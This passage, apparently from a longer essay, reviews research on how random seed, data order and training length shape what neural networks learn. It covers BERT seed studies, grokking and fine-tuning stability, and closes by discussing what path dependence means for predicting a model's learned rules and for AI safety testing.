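Suppose both products start at 0.001. While x₂ is set to zero in the first part of training, u₁ grows and u₂ stays at 0.001. Afterwards both grow by the same percentage, which preserves their ratio, until they add up to 1.

| x₂ is missing until | u₁ at that time | Final u₁ and u₂ | Loss on new inputs where x₁ is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.13 |
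| t = 1 | 0.007 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.39 |
| t = 2 | 0.052 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.48 |
| t = 4 | 0.75 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.50 |

At t = 2, the training loss has fallen by only a tenth, but the outcome is nearly fixed. All four runs end with a training loss of zero. As long as the two features agree, raising u₁ and lowering u₂ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so further training does not correct the imbalance. If the features differed slightly, this direction would be near-flat, and training would correct the imbalance very slowly.

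Depth makes the early phase much more important. With a single weight per feature, both weights would grow by the same amount instead of the same percentage. In that case, if x₂ returned when the first weight reached 0.052, the second would end at 0.47 instead of 0.02.

The example is only an analogy for the blurring experiment, because Achille and colleagues saw the damage on ordinary test images. They also tracked the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, which rose early in training and later fell. The network's sensitivity to blurring followed roughly the same pattern. Large eigenvalues dominate this sum, so it gives little information about near-flat directions.

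Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, looked for a similar effect in language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. The models trained on either English or something else, such as code or Finnish, for the first half of training, and mostly on English for the second half. Those that started with something else ended with a substantially higher loss on English. But the English-first models had also seen roughly twice as much English, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's order from the effect of its amount. Harwani and Zheng respond that each half was largely long enough for training to converge.

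In small image networks that first learned random labels, the lasting damage was large in narrow networks and very small in wide ones. This gives some reason to expect weaker effects in models with plenty of spare capacity.

### Models that differ only in their seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the output layer's random initial weights and the order of the examples. On the standard test, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

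The networks that failed relied mostly on which words the sentences shared. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work by Juneja and colleagues found these networks and the ones that used syntax in separate valleys of the loss. The two groups therefore differ by more than a near-flat displacement.

Some variation between seeds is noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but real differences between the networks would alone give a standard deviation of about 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be test-set noise.

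*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports six fine-tuning runs of a speech recognition model. All six started from exactly the same weights and differed only in the seed, so the starting weights cannot explain the differences between them. Word error rates varied by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run with the lowest error on the audiobook recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

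The seed also changed how unequally the model treated demographic groups. Most of this variation remained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training, so the order of the data is the most likely cause. Using a larger and more varied training set reduced the variation, but training for three epochs instead of one increased it.

Near-flat directions could produce this pattern. Along an unsettled direction, the spread from gradient noise keeps growing as training continues, and it barely shows on familiar inputs. But this explanation is a guess, because the three-epoch comparison used only four seeds and the study did not relate the differences to curvature.

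### Hidden differences that affect later learning

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on data whose structure they knew completely. The data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never included the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of one another.

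They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two line segments joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss predicted this accuracy poorly, as only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best. When the researchers recombined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders, neither factor alone predicted the result.

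One experiment looked for the cause by training two poor models further while pulling the activity in one layer toward that of a good model. After fine-tuning with the same pull, the poor models reached 0.28 and 0.27. Training them instead to imitate the good model's predictions left them at 0.07. In Pythia-160M, a real language model, copying activity from deep layers also raised accuracy on a test of two-step reasoning, from 0.256 to 0.403.

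In one variant, which involves weakly constrained directions more directly, the pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The models therefore learned two separate maps, and the data hardly constrained how one lay relative to the other. Supplying the missing statements afterwards did not join the maps, and accuracy reached only 0.11. Under the settling law, the new statements would add curvature and training would align the maps. What the network had already learned seems to have prevented this, as in the blurring experiment.

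### What stays the same across runs

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a large role for training history. In this study, about 50 dimensions captured nearly all the differences between CIFAR-10 networks' predictions. It covered 2,296 configurations of architecture, optimiser, regularisation and random start, with about 150,000 sets of predictions taken from about 70 points in each run.

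| Predictions on | Distance structure kept by 3 dimensions | By 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| the 50,000 training images | 76% | 98% |
| the 10,000 ordinary test images | 63% | 95% |

Architecture influenced the path most, followed by the optimiser, while different random starts gave very similar paths. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path.

Both sets of images come from the training distribution, so the similarity in predictions gives little information about near-flat directions. The weights had no such low-dimensional structure. For a fixed configuration, a few dimensions explained less of the variation in the weights as Mao and colleagues included more random starts. Either leftover starting values or exact degeneracy would produce similar predictions and dissimilar weights.

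In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), language models trained on data in different orders went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

Behaviour that training directly rewards also tends to be stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of fine-tuning a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

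*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether a trained behaviour survives along the straight line between two networks. For each of eleven models, one version learned to answer in French from translated answers, and another learned by imitating the model when it was given a written instruction. At its weakest point, the line kept a median of 98% of the trained improvement. German and Spanish gave similar results, and no path kept less than 86%. This is good evidence that separate runs can reach one connected region, but the test covered only the behaviour both versions learned, not what they do in situations that training left open.

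### Grokking as a test case

In grokking, the stopping time determines whether a network generalises at all. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. The networks are trained on some of the 2,809 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached its maximum, but test accuracy stayed low for a long time before rising sharply. Stopping during that plateau would leave a network that had only memorised its training examples.

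In one family of explanations, the output layer fits the training examples quickly while the first layer changes slowly and stays almost as random as it started. The first layer changes enough to represent the structure of the task only later in these explanations. The two-feature regression showed a simple version of such a delay, since its training loss was near zero long before its loss on new inputs had fallen.

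The other explanation uses the learning coefficient. It holds that memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data, but the posterior favours the generalising one because it is more degenerate. The measured coefficient peaked and then fell while accuracy on the held-out pairs increased, even though the researchers computed it from the training examples alone. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues peaked and fell similarly, but it rose again after the network had generalised, while the coefficient kept falling.

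The paper's formulas do not establish that the generalising solution is more degenerate. A more degenerate solution should have a lower coefficient, but with 1,024 hidden neurons the formulas give about 2,800 to 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising. These values are not really comparable, because the memorising one assumes a frozen first layer and so leaves out many weights. The generalising coefficient would also be lower if many neurons duplicated one another, but in the experiments the final value grew in proportion to the number of neurons. The main evidence is therefore the measured decline in the coefficient, which could be a result of the transition rather than its cause.

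The two explanations also address somewhat different questions. The paper uses the coefficient to rank solutions and leaves the timing to optimisation dynamics. It explicitly does not treat training time as a growing number of examples. Slow movement could therefore determine how long the delay lasts, even if degeneracy correctly predicts which solution training reaches.

Changing the learning rate of plain SGD could help show what moves the weights. Halving the rate should roughly double the number of steps before generalisation if the weights follow a weak gradient, and roughly quadruple it if noise-driven drift carries them to a more degenerate solution. Either result would apply only to held-out pairs from the same task, so it wouldn't show how the network behaves on unfamiliar kinds of input.

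### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Training for longer brings the parameters close to their best values for the pretraining data along more directions, but those values may work poorly for a later task. Springer and colleagues (2025) reported that language models with longer pretraining can be harder to fine-tune.

Kwok and colleagues found a related loss of stability in language models after longer pretraining. They took versions of BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, fine-tuned each twice, and slightly changed the weights in one of the two runs. The version with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers between the two fine-tuned networks on two of the language tasks, whereas longer pretraining had made pairs of their image networks more likely to share a valley. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, which they fine-tuned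 on mathematics problems. They suspect that the language models had become too closely fitted to the pretraining data.

This result and the river-valley experiments by Wen and colleagues can both hold, although they seem to conflict. In those experiments, the model that had probably moved farther along the valley floor benefited more from further training, but the models continued pretraining instead of switching to a new task. Neither result identifies the directions responsible, and a barrier after fine-tuning again suggests separate valleys.

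How much a model's weights have to change during fine-tuning may matter more for generalisation than how long the model was pretrained. Among the 278 models in the city experiment, those whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to generalise best (correlation −0.40). Yang and Park suggest that models whose weights changed more fitted the new task by changing what they had already learned.

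### Path dependence

In discussions of AI alignment, training is path-dependent if details such as the random seed, the order of the data or the stopping time change which rules or goals a model ends up with. If path dependence is low, developers could predict a model's rules from its data and architecture, and a second run would produce much the same model. High path dependence would mean that a safety test on one model provides limited reassurance about another trained with the same recipe, and that an intervention could work early in training but fail later.

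The experiments suggest that the effect of training history depends on the behaviour. It made little difference to the language a model reasoned in or to its predictions on ordinary images, which the training data largely determine. It made a large difference to whether BERT used syntax or shared words, and to whether Wang and Murfet's small transformers checked the nesting of parentheses or only counted them. In both cases, the two rules fitted the training data about equally well. The game-playing agent's two possible goals, fetching the coin and moving right, also fitted its training about equally well. But none of these seed experiments measured anything as general as a goal, and most used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

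Path dependence can arise in two ways that call for different remedies. If early training leads a network into one of several valleys, training it longer is unlikely to move it to another, so developers would have to change the data or the weights near the start of training. If networks share a valley but differ in position along near-flat directions, longer training or stronger weight decay should gradually make them more alike. The BERT networks with different rules seem to be in separate valleys. The speech models are more likely to share a valley, because they started from identical pretrained weights and performed almost identically on familiar recordings. Computing the loss along the straight lines between their weights would test this with little compute.
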